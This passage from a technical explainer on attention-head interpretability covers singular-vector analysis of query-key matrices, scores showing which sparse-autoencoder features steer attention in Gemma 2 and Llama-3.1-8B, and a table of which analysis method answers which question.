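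In one experiment, a small network learned to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with a head that had to attend whenever one specific feature was in the current token and another was in the source token. After training, the head's matrix had one large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value lined up with the two features. In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 such pairs, all 40 paired features lined up with singular vectors.

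A theorem explains the case with one pair. Suppose the head's target score is 1 when feature $x$ is in the current token and $y$ in the source token, and 0 otherwise. The trained matrix then has only one part, with

$$u \propto \Sigma_X^{-1}\, x, \qquad v \propto \Sigma_Y^{-1}\, y$$

where $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ describe how unevenly the features of each token spread over the space. If they spread equally in all directions, the singular vectors match the features exactly. With unevenness close to the highest level in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity in the toy network was still above 0.75.

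The true features of real models are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a prediction instead. If singular vectors match features, only a few terms in the sum should be large when a head attends strongly to a token. For the heads involved in the "John and Mary" task in Pythia-160M, one to four terms were usually enough to account for the attention to a token relative to the others. This count can be too low, because counting stops once the chosen terms reach the total. With terms of 5, 4, −3 and −3, the total is 3 and the first term alone exceeds it, so the count is one even though all four terms matter. But a separate measure also showed sparsity. The sparsity grew during training and disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random, so it doesn't come merely from a few large singular values.

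The method needs only the model's weights and one run on the prompt. But a head with 64-dimensional queries and keys has at most 64 pairs of singular vectors, while an induction head may have to match thousands of different words. When the toy network had more features than the head could represent separately, some had to share directions. Singular vectors are also not unique when two singular values are equal, and the individual directions are unreliable when the values are close. The tests in Pythia and GPT-2 covered heads that researchers already knew had a role in one task, and the results may be less clear for heads with many uses.

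### What a feature's weights show

Weights can also show what an SAE feature does to attention. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, pass the directions of residual-stream features through the query and key matrices of the next attention layer. For features $i$ and $j$ and one head, the result is a score:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

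Here $q_i$ is the query that feature $i$ produces, and $k_j$ is the key that feature $j$ produces. Applying the softmax to each row gives an imaginary attention pattern between features. Liu and Deng call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, it gives more than 95% of this attention to ten other features. They call a feature a key hub if the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average. The calculation needs no text, but it treats each token as containing a single feature, while real tokens contain many.

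The researchers checked the labels by ablating features in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing a query specialist changed the head's attention more than removing another feature active at the same token in 93 to 100% of pairs. For key hubs, the range was 88 to 98%. The median effect was 43 to 2,161 times as large for query specialists and 9 to 37 times as large for key hubs. These ratios are probably too high because ablating the specialist was usually a larger edit. The researchers tested each specialist on the text where it is most active and matched the other feature only by the length of its direction.

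Another result suggests that the measure reflects a real property of the model. In Gemma 2, the number of specialists rises and falls with a period of two layers, which matches the model's alternation between local and full attention. Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks this alternation, doesn't show the pattern.

In Gemma 2, features that promote or recognise a coherent set of words tended to take part less in attention than other features. A feature with a confusing dashboard may therefore have a clear role in directing attention, which readers would miss if the feature were described only from its top examples.

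### Which method suits which question

The methods answer different questions, and each leaves something open:

| Question | Method | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which heads matter for a task? | Ablating or patching whole heads | What each head does |
| What kinds of information does a layer write? | Attention SAE | Why heads attend where they do |
| What moves, and from which token to which? | Multitoken transcoder or Lorsa | For transcoders, why it moves; for Lorsa, whether units that share queries and keys are really separate |
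| Why did this token attend to that one? | QK attributions | Competition between tokens, and whatever the SAE misses |
| Which directions does a head compare? | Singular vectors | What the directions mean |
| Which features can steer the next layer's attention? | Query and key weights of features | Whether they do so on ordinary text |

Analysing whole heads is often enough to find where in a model something happens. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ablation to find the heads behind a wide range of abilities without analysing each head in depth. Such searches take a small fraction of the compute needed to train an SAE. Whole heads are also the natural unit for removing heads from a model or comparing two of them, as with heads 5.1 and 5.5.

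A whole head can also be enough to explain a behaviour on a narrow set of prompts, even if the head has other uses. Kamath and colleagues name heads after their role on the prompt they are studying and don't expect the names to hold in general. On a task with only digits to copy, it makes no difference that head 10.2 also completes web addresses. But it matters to someone who plans to remove the head from a working model, because a test on digits alone would not reveal that the model had become worse at completing web addresses.
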